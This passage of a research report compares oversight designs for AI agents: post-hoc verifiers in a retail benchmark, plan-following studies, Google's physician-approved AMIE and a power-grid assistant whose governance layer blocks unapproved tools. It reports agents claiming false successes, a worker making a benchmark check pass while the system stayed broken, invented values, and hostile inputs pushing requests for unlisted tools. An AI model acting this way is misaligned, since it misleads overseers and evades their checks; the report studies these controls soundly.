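| Evaluator with repair | 36.2% | 57.0% | $0.027 |
| Final verifier | 40.2% | 21.0% | $0.016 |
| Plan and all controls combined | 35.9% | 18.3% | $0.074 |

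The evaluator with repair roughly doubled the cost. With the model GLM-4 Air, it made repairs in 94% of runs and used more than five times as many tokens as the basic agent, yet the success rate dropped from 44% to 40%. When Zhang, Xu and Chen compared matched runs and weighted each model equally, they found that success rose by about four percentage points. This particular loop was therefore expensive for a small gain, but that doesn't show that repair is useless. In Rajasekaran's music program, an evaluator that could operate the finished product prompted repairs to several central features.

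The combined system had the fewest false passes but also the lowest success rate, and it cost more than five times as much as the basic agent. It included the plan, the tool-use rules, the evaluator, the verifier and a memory component. It completed only 142 runs, compared with about 235 for most of the others, so its low success rate may be partly due to a different mix of models and tasks.

The success column includes correct results that the verifier rejected. With the final verifier alone, 40.2% of results were correct, and 33.2% were both correct and accepted.

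### Putting a price on a false pass

Whether a plan or a verifier is the better investment depends on how much harm a wrong result does. Suppose a right result is worth *V* dollars and a false pass costs *L* dollars. Zhang, Xu and Chen calculate the value of an addition to the basic agent as

net value = *V* × Δ*P* + *L* × Δ*F* − Δ*C*

Δ*P* is the rise in the success rate, Δ*F* is the fall in the false-pass rate, and Δ*C* is the extra cost per run. All three come from matched runs with and without the addition. Setting the net value to zero gives the break-even loss, the cost of a false pass above which the addition is worth having:

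*L*\* = (Δ*C* − *V* × Δ*P*) / Δ*F*

On tasks that involve a change such as a refund or a cancellation, the combined system reduced false passes by 49.82 points in matched runs, but it also reduced success by 4.11 points and cost $0.0947 more per run. If a right result is worth $5, the system breaks even when a false pass costs (0.0947 + 5 × 0.0411) / 0.4982, or about $0.60. If a false pass costs $2, the net gain is 1.00 − 0.21 − 0.09, or about $0.70 per run.

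The same calculation for the other additions, again with a right result worth $5, gives:

| Addition | Δ*P* | Δ*F* | Δ*C* | Value if a false pass costs $2 | Value if it costs $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prewritten plan | 0.190 | 0.168 | $0.004 | $1.28 | $34.44 |
| Final verifier | 0 | 0.484 | $0.008 | $0.96 | $96.75 |
| Plan and all controls combined | −0.041 | 0.498 | $0.095 | $0.70 | $99.34 |

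The matched runs with the verifier had a success rate 6.55 points higher. The verifier can't have caused this, because it gave its verdict only after each run had ended, so the table lists the gain as zero. On these figures, the verifier is worth more than the plan once a false pass costs more than about $3. It also avoids nearly as many false passes as the combined system, at a twelfth of the extra cost.

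The formula leaves out some costs. It counts a right result as a full success even if the verifier refuses it. The verifier refused right results in 7% of all retail runs, and if each of them loses its $5 value, the verifier's break-even loss rises from about 2 cents to about 74 cents. The plan's extra cost of less than half a cent also excludes the time of the person who wrote it. In a real shop, where each customer wants something different, that person's time would be the largest cost by far. The researchers also assumed the dollar values of successes and losses instead of taking them from a real shop.

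### A rejection does not return the refund

The formula's most serious omission is timing. The verifier gives its verdict after the agent has already made its changes. Suppose the agent refunds $80 to the wrong account and tells the customer that the matter is settled. A rejection can keep the shop from recording the case as solved and can alert an employee, but the $80 has already been sent. Zhang, Xu and Chen point out that a rejection may leave earlier refunds and cancellations in place, but their formula still counts the whole loss *L* as avoided whenever the verifier rejects a wrong result.

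How much loss a rejection prevents depends on the mistake. If the agent forgot to exchange the lamp, an employee can still do it, and the customer has lost a little time. But if the agent cancelled an order for the last item in stock, an employee may not be able to restore it.

The prewritten plan works earlier than the verifier, by making some wrong actions less likely. If a false pass costs $200 and a rejection lets employees recover only a third of that, the verifier is worth about $32 per run, less than the plan's $34. The study's ranking holds only if most of the harm comes from someone relying on the false report rather than from the action itself.

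To prevent the refund, a check would have to run whenever the agent calls one of the seven tools that change the database, and hold the call until there is a verdict. The power-grid assistant described later blocks actions in this way until a person approves them. Checking early is harder in one respect, because the verifier has only the conversation so far and the customer may still add a condition or change their mind. The study didn't test such a check. Its evaluator with repair did intervene during the conversation but still allowed almost as many false passes as the basic agent, so an early check helps only if it can recognise the error.

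Better evidence might help both kinds of check. A verifier that reads only the last eight messages sees what the agent claimed to have done. If it could also look up the order, it could compare the claim with the database, much as Leni reads back the values in a saved spreadsheet. The verifier would need only the six read-only tools, so it couldn't change anything.

### Do agents carry out the plans they declare?

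A plan can also fail because the executor doesn't follow it. In the telecom part of *τ²-Bench*, which resembles the router example, a simulated customer holds the phone and changes its settings on the agent's instructions. Barres and colleagues found that success fell by around 20 points when the agent had to guide the customer instead of controlling everything itself. The models date from early 2025 and the customer was another language model, so the gap may be different with newer models or human customers.

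Models don't reliably follow their own plans either. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested three models on simulated household chores, two sets of website tasks and a set of software repairs. In the first condition, the model worked without a plan, choosing one action at a time in response to the last result. In the second, it wrote a plan, then worked the same way with the plan in its prompt. In the third, the software enforced the plan's structure.

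A program compared the plans from the second condition with the actions that followed. A run counted as faithful if the agent carried out every step the program could check, in the declared order, even if it took extra actions in between. Depending on the model, 22% to 27% of runs were faithful on household chores, 12% to 25% on software repairs, 28% to 45% on one set of website tasks, and 42% to 68% on the other.

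The models were less likely to follow longer plans in full. On household chores, they followed every step in 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but in only 5% to 21% of plans with six or seven. Some decline is inevitable when every step has to match. An agent that follows each step 80% of the time would fully follow about 37% of the shorter plans and 24% of the longer ones, which is close to the result for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The other two models declined much more steeply, so they apparently followed each step less reliably when plans were longer.

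The percentages are rough because they depend heavily on what one counts as following a plan. Two people independently judged 100 of the household runs and agreed on 71, scoring 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The program's agreement with each of them was about as low. An agent may also have a good reason to depart from its plan, for example when the mug isn't on the countertop after all.

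The success rates don't depend on that judgement. For DeepSeek V4 Flash they were:

| Tasks | No plan | Plan in the prompt | Best enforced structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores (ALFWorld) | 44.0% | 48.0% | 91.8% |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 38.4% | 36.0% | 44.2% |
| Websites (WebArena) | 45.5% | 47.2% | 58.0% |
| Websites (Mind2Web) | 5.8% | 3.8% | 5.7% |

Putting the plan in the prompt made little difference. Across the three models and four sets of tasks, it raised success in six cases and lowered it in six. This agrees with the shop experiment, where most models gained little from plans they had written themselves.

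Enforcing the structure helped more, but the last column overstates the benefit because Oota and colleagues tried four structures on every task and reported the best one afterwards. On household chores, the best was "search", which carries out about three different plans, each from a fresh start, and has a judge pick the best outcome. When the basic agent also received three attempts and the same judge, search still scored 12 to 38 points higher on those chores, so extra attempts explain only part of the advantage. A customer-service agent can't use this method on live orders, because it would have to refund the same customer in three different ways and then undo two of the refunds.

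A structure that breaks the task into sub-goals and hands them to workers in turn also raised DeepSeek's success on household chores, to 84%, and it needs only one run. When the models chose a structure for each task, they did no better than random picks that used each structure as often as the models had. DeepSeek reached 72% on household chores with its own choices, but would have reached 92% by always using search.

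A separate model scored the written plans from 0 to 3, and on household chores these scores were almost unrelated to success, with a correlation that never exceeded 0.18. DeepSeek's plans scored 2.84 on average when they were part of the prompt, and 48% of those runs succeeded. Its plans for search scored 2.53, and 91% succeeded. Most plans scored highly, which leaves little variation to correlate with success, and a person might judge plans better than the model did. Even so, a plan that looks sensible to the person approving it is weak evidence that the agent will succeed.

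### Starting with one worker

If one agent has difficulty following a plan, dividing the plan among several might make each part easier, but information can get lost when one agent hands work to another. Joshi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness*, describe a system from the company Spine AI that divides work cautiously. A planner assigns the work, one or more workers do it, and a reviewer compares the result with the user's original request. The reviewer then submits the result or orders more work.

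Before the system is used in a new field, a setup agent writes and revises the instructions for these roles. It must start with a single worker and add structure only when a test shows that it helps. According to the agent's instructions, splitting a task for its own sake "usually" hurts coherence and accuracy. The agent must run the alternatives on the same tasks, one approach at a time, and judge the output without seeing official scores.

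The finished system hardly ever split a task. Of 720 runs on command-line tasks, medical questions, application building and drug-discovery questions, 703 used one worker and 17 used two. In 13 of those 17, the second worker started only after the first had finished, usually to correct something. The developers adopted the warning about splitting as a rule, and they publish no comparison that measures the harm from splitting. They acknowledge that tasks with several independent parts would be a broader test.

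Experiments by Oota and colleagues offer some direct evidence that the effect of splitting the work depends on the task and the model. The structure that gives sub-goals to workers nearly doubled DeepSeek's success on household chores compared with no plan. On Mind2Web, it lowered DeepSeek's success from 5.8% to 4.1% and Qwen's from 4.2% to 2.9%, but raised Gemma's from 5.1% to 8.3%. These mixed results support the developers' rule of testing first.

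Joshi and colleagues did compare their whole system with a single direct answer. They used 53 questions from HealthBench Professional, where graders score answers to clinicians against criteria written by physicians:

| Model doing the work | Direct answer | Full system | Mean change | Median change | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 52.9 | 72.8 | +19.9 | −1.5 | $0.29 → $2.13 |
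| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60.7 | 59.7 | −1.1 | −0.05 | $0.16 → $1.16 |

With Fable, the average score rose by 19.9 points, although the typical answer scored slightly lower. Five questions account for 12.8 of those points. Scores can be negative, and on one request to translate care instructions the score rose from −100 to 100 before the adjustment for length. On 32 of the 53 questions, the two answers met the criteria equally well. The benchmark deducts about 1.5 points for every 500 extra characters, so longer answers could explain the small median loss.

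This pattern suggests that the system corrects an occasional disastrous answer and otherwise only adds time and expense. The average time per question rose from 35 seconds to nearly seven minutes. Preventing a few disasters may justify this for medical questions, but the version with Opus cost seven times as much as a direct answer and gained nothing. The Fable version may have improved because its planner and reviewer were Opus, so a different model checked the work. The comparison can't confirm this, because Fable's safeguards also passed some questions to Opus and the researchers ran each arrangement only once.

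On 74 software tasks, the system with Fable solved 61 and Fable alone solved 60. The headline results, such as 83 of 89 command-line tasks solved, come from the developers' own tests of complete systems. The setup agent had practised on some of those tasks. None of these figures measures the effect of the planner or the reviewer separately.

The records of individual runs show how a reviewer can help. In one task, a worker had to read text from the instructions for a 3D printer and wrote a capital Z where the text had a small one. The reviewer redrew the letters from the original file, found the error and asked for a correction to that character only. In another, a database query returned results that looked right when printed, but two columns contained text instead of numbers. The reviewer again asked for one narrow repair. In both cases the reviewer went back to the source material, which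 the shop's verifier could not do.

The developers had moved the reviewer in this direction during setup. At first they instructed it to check accuracy and coverage in general. For medical questions, they later instructed it to work out the key facts from the original conversation instead of accepting the planner's account. But in those tasks the reviewer starts as a copy of the planner's session, so the planner's interpretation is already in its context.

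Checking can also do damage. In a task with a simulated Windows computer, the desktop worked until keyboard and restart tests disturbed it. A worker then restored the expected picture on the screen and reported that the interface was still stuck, but the result passed the benchmark's official checks.

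## Guardrailed AMIE: the AI takes the history, a physician authorizes the advice

The customer-service verifier returned its verdict after the refund had gone out. In Google's guardrailed AMIE, a medical research system from July 2025, the AI interviews patients by text chat, but a physician must approve any diagnosis or treatment advice before the patient sees it.

Earlier versions of AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) told patients during the chat what might be wrong with them. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) moved that advice from the chat into a draft for the physician.

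### Why a physician has the last word

Laws around the world reserve diagnosis and treatment for licensed professionals, who are accountable for the result. These laws apply however good the model is, much like the human-oversight duties in the EU AI Act, which this report covers alongside the power-grid assistant. PentestGPT, by contrast, needed a person partly because a chatbot in 2023 could not run commands, and better software removed that need.

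Licensing can restrict where a patient may be during a remote appointment. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a later trial of AMIE at a Boston clinic, one patient finished her chat with the system, but the clinic had to cancel her remote appointment because she was outside Massachusetts.

Physicians commonly oversee and answer for the work of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and in some places they must co-sign the prescriptions or tests that these colleagues propose. Vedadi and her co-authors extended co-signing to all of what they call "individualized medical advice", which means a diagnosis for a particular patient or a recommendation tailored to them, such as a drug, a test, a referral or a change of habits.

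### From the interview to a draft message

Three agents, built on Google's model Gemini 2.0 Flash, divide the work. The dialogue agent conducts the interview in three phases:

1. It asks about the complaint, its history and the patient's background, until it has enough for a first list of possible diagnoses or reaches a limit on the number of turns.
2. It asks questions that would tell the candidates on the list apart, and updates the list after each answer.
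3. It summarizes what it has heard, asks the patient to correct the summary, takes any last questions, and explains that a physician will receive the transcript.

The patient never sees the list of diagnoses. But worried patients ask for a diagnosis, and a model trained to be helpful may give one even if its instructions forbid it. So a guardrail agent reads every reply before the patient sees it. If it finds individual advice, it rewrites the reply, up to three times per turn.

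To test this check, three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from 100 earlier AMIE conversations. They agreed about 80% of the time, which shows that the boundary of "advice" is vague. Gemini matched labels based on the two students who agreed most 95.96% of the time, but this figure may overstate its accuracy because the researchers had also used these conversations to tune the prompt. If errors were independent, roughly 41% of conversations would contain at least one wrong verdict, at about 13 turns each. Many of those verdicts would be false rejections, which only lead to a rewrite, and a false pass does harm only when the dialogue agent has also given advice it shouldn't have.

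After the chat, a third agent writes a SOAP note, a medical note with four standard parts: the patient's account (Subjective), measurements and findings (Objective), the likely diagnoses with reasons (Assessment) and the next steps (Plan). The agent writes the first two parts from the transcript and bases the other two on them. It then turns the whole note into a plain-language message to the patient.

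The physician sees the transcript, the note and the draft message side by side on a screen that the researchers designed with ten practising physicians. The physician can edit everything except the transcript, and then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

### A loose fit with the four roles

During the interview, the dialogue agent acts as planner, generator and executor because it decides what to ask next, writes the question and sends it. The note agent is a generator that also plans in the medical sense, since it proposes the tests and the treatment.

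The guardrail agent evaluates only whether a reply contains advice, not whether its medical content is correct. It also does some generating, because it rewrites the replies it rejects. None of the three agents is responsible for judging the finished diagnosis, so the physician does this as well as acting as the operator. The software delivers the approved message, and the patient carries out its recommendations.

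The message to the patient is the state-changing action, and a physician must sign it before it is sent. The AI asks its interview questions without such approval.

A newer version of AMIE, built for video calls, separates planning more clearly. *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* (Palepu and Schaekermann, 2026) describes one agent that talks, a second that plans in the background, and a third that watches and listens for signs such as laboured breathing. Google split the roles because careful reasoning takes longer than a patient will wait for an answer.

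### Review after the interview instead of during it

Other medical chatbots have relied on live supervision. With Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan, a physician must rate every reply within 15 minutes. In the Boston trial, a physician watched each chat from start to finish on a shared screen.

Live supervision occupies the physician for as long as the patient takes to type. The Boston supervisors noticed that older patients often took a long time, partly because they typed slowly and partly because they had more to report. Screen sharing also required a laptop or desktop computer, and about 7% of enrolled patients could not finish because of device problems.

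If the physician reviews the case afterwards, the physician and patient don't have to be available at the same time, and a patient who types slowly doesn't take up more of the physician's time. The guardrail makes this delay acceptable by keeping advice out of the conversation until the review. A live supervisor can correct a wrong diagnosis immediately, but by the time a physician reads the transcript that evening, the patient may already have acted on it.

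Because of the delay, the reviewing physician can't ask the patient questions during the interview and may not notice a gap in the history until the patient has gone. Emergencies are a harder problem. Read literally, the definition of individual advice covers telling someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance, and withholding that advice until a physician logs in would be dangerous. In interviews after the trial, physicians asked for more options than the two they had, including calling the patient, ordering tests and sending for an ambulance.

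### Sixty simulated consultations

Vedadi and colleagues tested the system with actors who played patients in 60 written scenarios, each with a known diagnosis. The same actor played each scenario three times, once with guardrailed AMIE, once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, and once with a physician who had at most about five years of experience. All three worked by text chat under the same ban on advice, and the clinicians wrote their own notes and draft messages.

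Twenty more experienced physicians then reviewed the cases without knowing who had conducted the interview. They were instructed to act as if they were responsible for the patient. A separate group of 19 physicians rated the interviews, the drafts before and after editing, and the reviewers' decisions.

| | Guardrailed AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
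|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice in the interview | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Raters judged the overall result favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

AMIE also asked about 64% of the warning signs listed for each scenario, compared with 40% and 52% for the two groups of clinicians, though a good clinician would not ask about all of them. The diagnosis figures come from an automated rater running on the same Gemini model as AMIE. But the rater only had to compare each diagnosis with a known answer, and physicians also rated AMIE highest.

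AMIE followed the ban on advice fairly well. It may have broken the ban in 10% of conversations, but the rater found only one instance in each and called none definite. In one borderline case, AMIE said that a more detailed log of blood-pressure readings would be helpful. When an actor asked whether the problem could be cancer, AMIE declined to discuss specific possibilities. By contrast, an early-career physician told a pregnant patient with epilepsy that blood work was on its way and that the dose needed adjusting, before any reviewer had seen the case. Only one person rated each conversation, and the medical students' disagreements suggest that another rater would have used a different threshold.

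The comparison is much less informative about the clinicians. They had no training in this way of working, which conflicts with their habits. Medical schools teach physicians to link their questions to a diagnosis as they go, and independent physicians normally share their conclusions. A model follows an unusual instruction more easily. Text chat also favours a system that can type long, sympathetic replies without effort. Vedadi and her co-authors warn that the results are little guide to how these professions perform in ordinary practice. Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for the study.

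### The physicians' edits improved few diagnoses

The reviewers sent AMIE's message in 56 of the 60 scenarios and asked for a follow-up consultation in the other four. They made many edits before sending the messages. Across all three groups, they saw a clinically significant reason to change about 40% of the sections. In AMIE's drafts, they saw such a reason for half the treatment plans and 37% of the diagnostic assessments.

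Some of the edits were clearly useful. AMIE's notes contained invented or misremembered details at a rate of 12.5%, compared with 14.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 21% for the early-career physicians. In one case AMIE left the patient's upper right abdominal pain out of the note and, partly for that reason, rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. According to the researchers' reading of the edits, reviewers consistently corrected such errors. They also often added a recommendation for more urgent care.

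Yet the independent raters found little overall benefit from the edits. The edits improved the quality of AMIE's diagnoses in about 4 of 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about one time in twenty. Edits improved the diagnosis more often in the clinicians' drafts, in 20% of the early-career physicians' cases and 17% of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants'. In AMIE's treatment plans, the edits tended to worsen the choice of tests and improve the follow-up arrangements.

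For AMIE's cases, the raters considered the reviewer's decision appropriate in only half of the scenarios. In 43%, they thought the reviewer had not edited the message properly, and in the remaining 7%, they thought there was too little information.

There are several possible explanations besides poor judgement. A draft that scores very well has more room to fall than to rise, so some decline is expected after any change. The reviewers were editing for several readers, including the patient, other clinicians and billing staff, while the raters may have had a different reader in mind. The reviewers had also not been trained for the task. Finally, the rating scales miss some things, such as an added warning about when to seek help.

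Even so, the trial provides much better evidence of the physician's authority than of the physician's accuracy as an evaluator. The gate guarantees that a licensed person decides, but not that the decision is better than the draft, even when that person is an expert. This limit also matters for the lay users discussed in a later section. Sixty scenarios are also too few to show whether physicians catch rare, dangerous mistakes, which is the benefit that matters most in medicine. Researchers could test this more directly by planting known errors in the drafts and counting how many the reviewers miss, as they can with a model that judges plans.

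### Where the time saving comes from

Reviewing one of AMIE's cases took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation took in an earlier AMIE study. The comparison is between two studies, and typing is slower than talking, so the time saved over an ordinary visit could be much smaller. AMIE's cases took slightly longer to review than the clinicians' cases, probably because its notes were longer. Reviewers often shortened the notes, and in interviews they said the editing was mentally demanding.

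Good drafts do not save time by themselves. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians rated AI-written reports on 24 cases as about as good as their own, but the work took as long as before because they were still responsible for every statement and had to verify each one. The study calls this an "accountability paradox". Guardrailed AMIE avoids part of the problem because it takes over the interview as well as the writing. But the reviewer depends on the transcript, much as the models in the router example depended on the owner's report, and can't check details that the interview didn't cover.

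### Real patients, with a physician watching

The Boston trial tested AMIE with real patients between April and November 2025. It used newer Gemini models than the guardrailed system and was set up differently. AMIE cautiously told patients about possible diagnoses, as topics to raise with their physician, while a supervising physician watched live. Another physician saw the patient within five days and was supposed to read the transcript and a summary first.

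Of 114 patients who began, 100 finished the chat. The supervisors could stop a chat because of a risk of harm to the patient or others, distress caused by the AI, potential clinical harm, or the patient's own request, but they never had to. With 100 chats, the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be up to about 3%.

The first report, from March 2026, mentions three interventions by supervisors. One asked further questions to rule out an emergency, one clarified when to seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. The study appeared in *The Lancet* in October, and Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats. If supervisors had reviewed the chats only afterwards, they could not have intervened while the chats were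 under way.

For the 98 patients who also kept their appointment, Brodeur and colleagues compared AMIE's list of up to seven candidate diagnoses with the diagnosis in the medical record eight weeks later. The list included the recorded diagnosis in 90% of cases, and AMIE's first choice was right in 56%. Raters who did not know the source found AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans similar in quality to the physicians', though the physicians' plans were more practical and cheaper. The physicians had more information, since they could examine the patient, open the medical record and read AMIE's transcript.

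AMIE's confidence grew during the conversation whether or not it ended up with the right diagnosis, so reviewers can't use that confidence to decide which cases to read closely.

The trial also showed that a review step can easily fail in a working clinic. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, physicians reported that they had not read AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment, partly because research staff had to send the documents by email. This did little harm in Boston, where the physician was about to talk to the patient anyway. In the guardrailed design, however, reading the case may be the physician's only contact with it, so signing off without reading the transcript would provide no check on the advice.

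The patients were also easier to treat safely than the general public, because the clinic had already screened out emergencies and the study excluded known pregnancies and mental-health complaints. The study therefore did not test whether AMIE can recognize a real emergency. It also had no comparison group, and patients who knew that a physician was watching may have behaved differently.

In February 2026, Schaekermann and Chen announced a larger study in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. Google and the healthcare provider Included Health would compare conversational AI with standard practice among patients across the United States. The study was still running in August.

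## An assistant for power-grid operators that cannot act without approval

In guardrailed AMIE, a physician approved the final message, but a language model decided which replies in the chat counted as advice. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes an assistant in which ordinary software enforces all such limits. It is designed for the control room of a transmission grid, the high-voltage network that carries electricity from power stations to towns. The operator asks a question in plain language, and a language model chooses an analysis tool and fills in its inputs. Software then checks the request, does the calculation, and holds certain requests until the operator approves them.

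Getting one result from an existing control-room dashboard takes five to eight interactions, such as opening a panel, selecting a data source and entering parameters. With the assistant, it takes one request. The assistant works on a "digital twin", a computer model that takes in measurements from a real system. This one represents the Greek transmission network, with 46 lines and 35 junctions.

### What the model may ask for

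The model can request nine tools. Six only retrieve measurements, notifications and the layout of the network, or simulate the grid at a given hour. The other three need approval. One simulates the failure of power lines, and two start forecasts. The researchers require approval for any tool that could change the system's state, trigger notifications or start an outside process.

None of the nine tools can operate a switch on the real grid, so the assistant's state-changing actions are mild, and people still carry out everything that affects the electricity supply.

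The model is both planner and generator, because it picks the next tool and writes the request. A program that the researchers call the governance layer performs most of the evaluator's tasks. It sits between the model and the digital twin, and the model can reach tools only through it.

### From a request to a log entry

When an operator asks what would happen if two particular lines failed together, the model writes a short request in structured text that names the outage simulation and the two lines. The model may write only tool requests like this one or final answers. The layer reads both as data and never runs them as code, so a request can't take effect without passing the checks.

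The layer first checks that the tool is on its list and that the inputs have the right form, which would rule out an impossible date. It also checks whether it has already handled the same call for this question. The outage simulation needs approval, so before running anything, the layer creates a single-use approval token and shows the operator a prompt with an explanation.

The operator approves by confirming the prompt on the screen. Typing "go ahead" into the chat has no effect, so a casual remark can't count as permission. The approval token is valid only for one operator, session, tool and pair of lines, so approval to simulate one pair can't be used for another. The token expires after five minutes by default and works only once, even if two confirmations arrive at the same moment.

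The digital twin then runs the simulation. The log receives one entry when the operator uses the token and another when the run finishes, so a reader can tell an approved action that failed from one that nobody approved. It also records rejected and expired tokens.

This gate works before the tool runs, unlike the customer-service verifier. The layer's checks take 12 to 16 milliseconds per request, compared with almost two seconds for the language model.

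### Four rules

The layer enforces four rules on every run:

1. Only tools on the list can run.
2. No run can exceed its limit on steps, which is normally five.
3. No tool with side effects can run without the operator's approval.
4. Every number in the results must come from the digital twin's output or from the checked inputs.

To enforce the fourth rule, the layer doesn't let the model write numbers. It condenses the digital twin's output into a short summary of values, such as the highest value or the number of overloaded lines, and labels each one, for example F1 or F2. The model refers to the label, and the layer fills in the value with its unit, time and source. If the model types a number, the layer withholds the answer and shows a standard summary instead. If more than half of the expected measurements are missing, the operator gets a notice about the gap instead of an answer.

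The model still writes the words around the numbers, so it could describe a normal voltage as alarming. The rule also can't guarantee that a number is the one the operator asked for.

Mandatory approval seems to be uncommon in language-model systems for power grids. Mylonas and colleagues compared their design with seven earlier systems. The publication on one described human validation, but no step that blocks actions without approval. The publications on the other six reported no such mechanism, though some of these systems may have one.

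### What the tests found

The researchers wrote 118 tasks, including data lookups, simulations, requests that need approval, malformed requests, and cases with missing data, failing services or hostile inputs. They ran each task five times with Mistral-Nemo, a small language model hosted on their own computer. Test software scored the 590 runs from the log, not from the model's account of what it had done.

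The system completed 553 runs successfully (93.7%), and no run broke any of the four rules. Another five answers were too ambiguous for the software to score. Two of the researchers judged these without knowing which version of the system had produced them and accepted four.

The other 32 runs failed because of the model's choices. In 11 it chose the wrong tool or inputs, and in seven it listed the tables it had searched instead of the ones it had found. Six failures came from the 70 runs with hostile inputs. In five of these the model refused or strayed from the task, and in the sixth the layer could not read its reply as a permitted action. Hostile inputs also led the model to request tools outside the list 15 times, and the layer blocked every request.

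The researchers then ran the tasks three times with each of four models, 1,416 runs in all:

| Model | Tasks completed | Runs that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 94.1% | 0 of 354 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 92.4% | 0 of 354 |
| Command-R 35B | 91.0% | 0 of 354 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 89.8% | 0 of 354 |

The smallest model did best, probably because the researchers had developed the prompt with it. When they made Mistral-Nemo's output more random, the model chose the right tool 91.9% of the time instead of 96.8%, but again no run broke a rule.

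Success varies because it depends on things that only the model does, such as understanding the question and choosing the right source. But the layer applies the same checks to every request, sensible or foolish, regardless of the model's reasons for making it. Similarly, in Blocksworld, a bad planner left more problems unsolved but could not get an invalid plan past VAL.

However, VAL checked whether a plan reached its goal, whereas this layer checks only whether a request is permitted and correctly formed. A system that refused every request would also follow all four rules, so the perfect score measures containment, and the success rate is needed to show that the assistant is useful.

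### How much a clean record proves

The researchers calculate how unreliable the layer could be and still produce a clean record. If it keeps a rule with probability *p* on each run, the chance of *n* clean runs is *pⁿ*. Setting this to 5% gives a lower bound:

*p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

The bound is 99.5% for 590 clean runs and 99.8% for 1,416. But most of these runs gave the model no reason to request a tool that needs approval. The stricter test of the approval gate covered 180 of the 1,416 runs. The bound for those 180 is 98.3%, which by itself would still allow about one failure in 60.

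The formula also treats the runs as independent, although they repeated the same tasks and only 87 of the 118 requests had distinct wording. The design is a better reason for confidence than the count, because a check in ordinary code always gives the same verdict on the same input. If it works once on one kind of request, it should keep working.

This argument assumes that the layer's code is correct and cannot be bypassed. The study takes both for granted and leaves formal verification of the code to future work. Such code can fail, as when the penetration-testing harness described earlier began to survey a target that was not on its own list.

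### Taking the checks away

To find out what the layer contributes, Mylonas and colleagues removed it and gave the same model direct access to the tools. In another version they kept the layer but replaced the model with a simple program that matches requests against a fixed vocabulary. Each version ran all the tasks three times:

| | Full system | Model without the layer | Layer without the model |
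|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an unapproved action | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Answers in which every number had support | 199 of 199 | 107 of 273 | 199 of 199 |
| Ordinary lookups, simulations and workflows completed | 92.5% | 47.3% | 77.4% |

Without the layer, all 45 runs that needed approval went ahead unapproved. The stripped-down system had no step at which to wait for confirmation, and the model did not add one itself. In 36 of the 45 runs, the task was an ordinary request for the action, so the result doesn't mean that the model was trying to escape control.

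The numbers also got much worse. The model still chose the right tool 95.2% of the time, but it often misreported what the tool returned. It invented values in all 30 runs with missing data. A larger model would probably handle raw data better than Mistral-Nemo did, so the gap might be smaller with a current model.

The simple program completed more than three quarters of the ordinary tasks. It failed all the tasks that took several steps and confused wind with solar power twice per round. The language model's advantage was therefore about 15 percentage points on these tasks, although real operators might vary their phrasing more than the researchers' templates did.

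The researchers also switched off one check at a time, testing each change on the tasks most likely to reveal its effect:

| Check switched off | What happened |
|---|---|
| Form of the inputs | 18 of 36 malformed requests went through to execution |
| List of permitted tools | All 9 requests for other tools got past the layer |
| Approval gate | All 45 actions went ahead without approval |
| Limit on steps | 33 of 78 runs exceeded five steps, and one made 14 calls |
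| Summaries of results | The layer had to withhold 60 of 132 answers, compared with 2 before |
| Check on numbers | 1 of 132 answers reached the operator with an unsupported number |
| Summaries and check on numbers | 9 of 132 answers did so |

The nine requests for other tools failed anyway because the model named tools that didn't exist. To check that the list had an effect, the researchers added a harmless hidden tool. The layer blocked this tool when the list was on, but the tool ran when the list was off.

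Each of the first four checks protected against a different problem, and switching one off left the others working. The last two overlap, because summaries make the model less likely to write a number of its own and the check on numbers catches most of the remaining cases. With everything switched on, the check on numbers withheld two answers, one of them wrongly, because the model had typed out a correct number instead of using the label.

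### A program gave the approvals

In these tests, software took the place of the human operator and approved the model's proposals through the same channel that a person would use. It also tried to reuse tokens, and the layer rejected them. The tests show that the gate waits for approval, but they don't show whether a person would make good decisions.

In three of the failed runs, the task was to simulate the failure of two lines, but the model's proposal named only one. The tool was on the list, the input had the right form, and the gate held the proposal for approval, so all three runs followed the approval rule even though the proposal was wrong.

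An operator who approved such a proposal would receive an accurate simulation of losing one line instead of two. Grid companies generally plan for the loss of any single line, so the result would probably look reassuring, even if losing both lines would overload the network. The scoring software detected the omission because it had the correct inputs on file, but an operator would have to compare the prompt with their request, possibly while dealing with a real fault. People can also approve too readily, which the next section covers.

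In this design, the person who makes the request also approves it. The gate lets them notice if the model misunderstood, but they are less likely to notice a mistake in their own request, such as the wrong line number, so catching it would take a second person.

The approval gate also doesn't cover the 11 runs in which the model chose the wrong tool or inputs for an ordinary task, because those runs changed nothing and so needed no approval. In five, the model picked a similar but wrong source, such as solar output when the request was for wind. In others, it used the neighbouring day or hour. Every number was real, and each answer included its source and time, so an attentive operator could have spotted the error. But an operator who missed it might make a switching decision based on the wrong figure.

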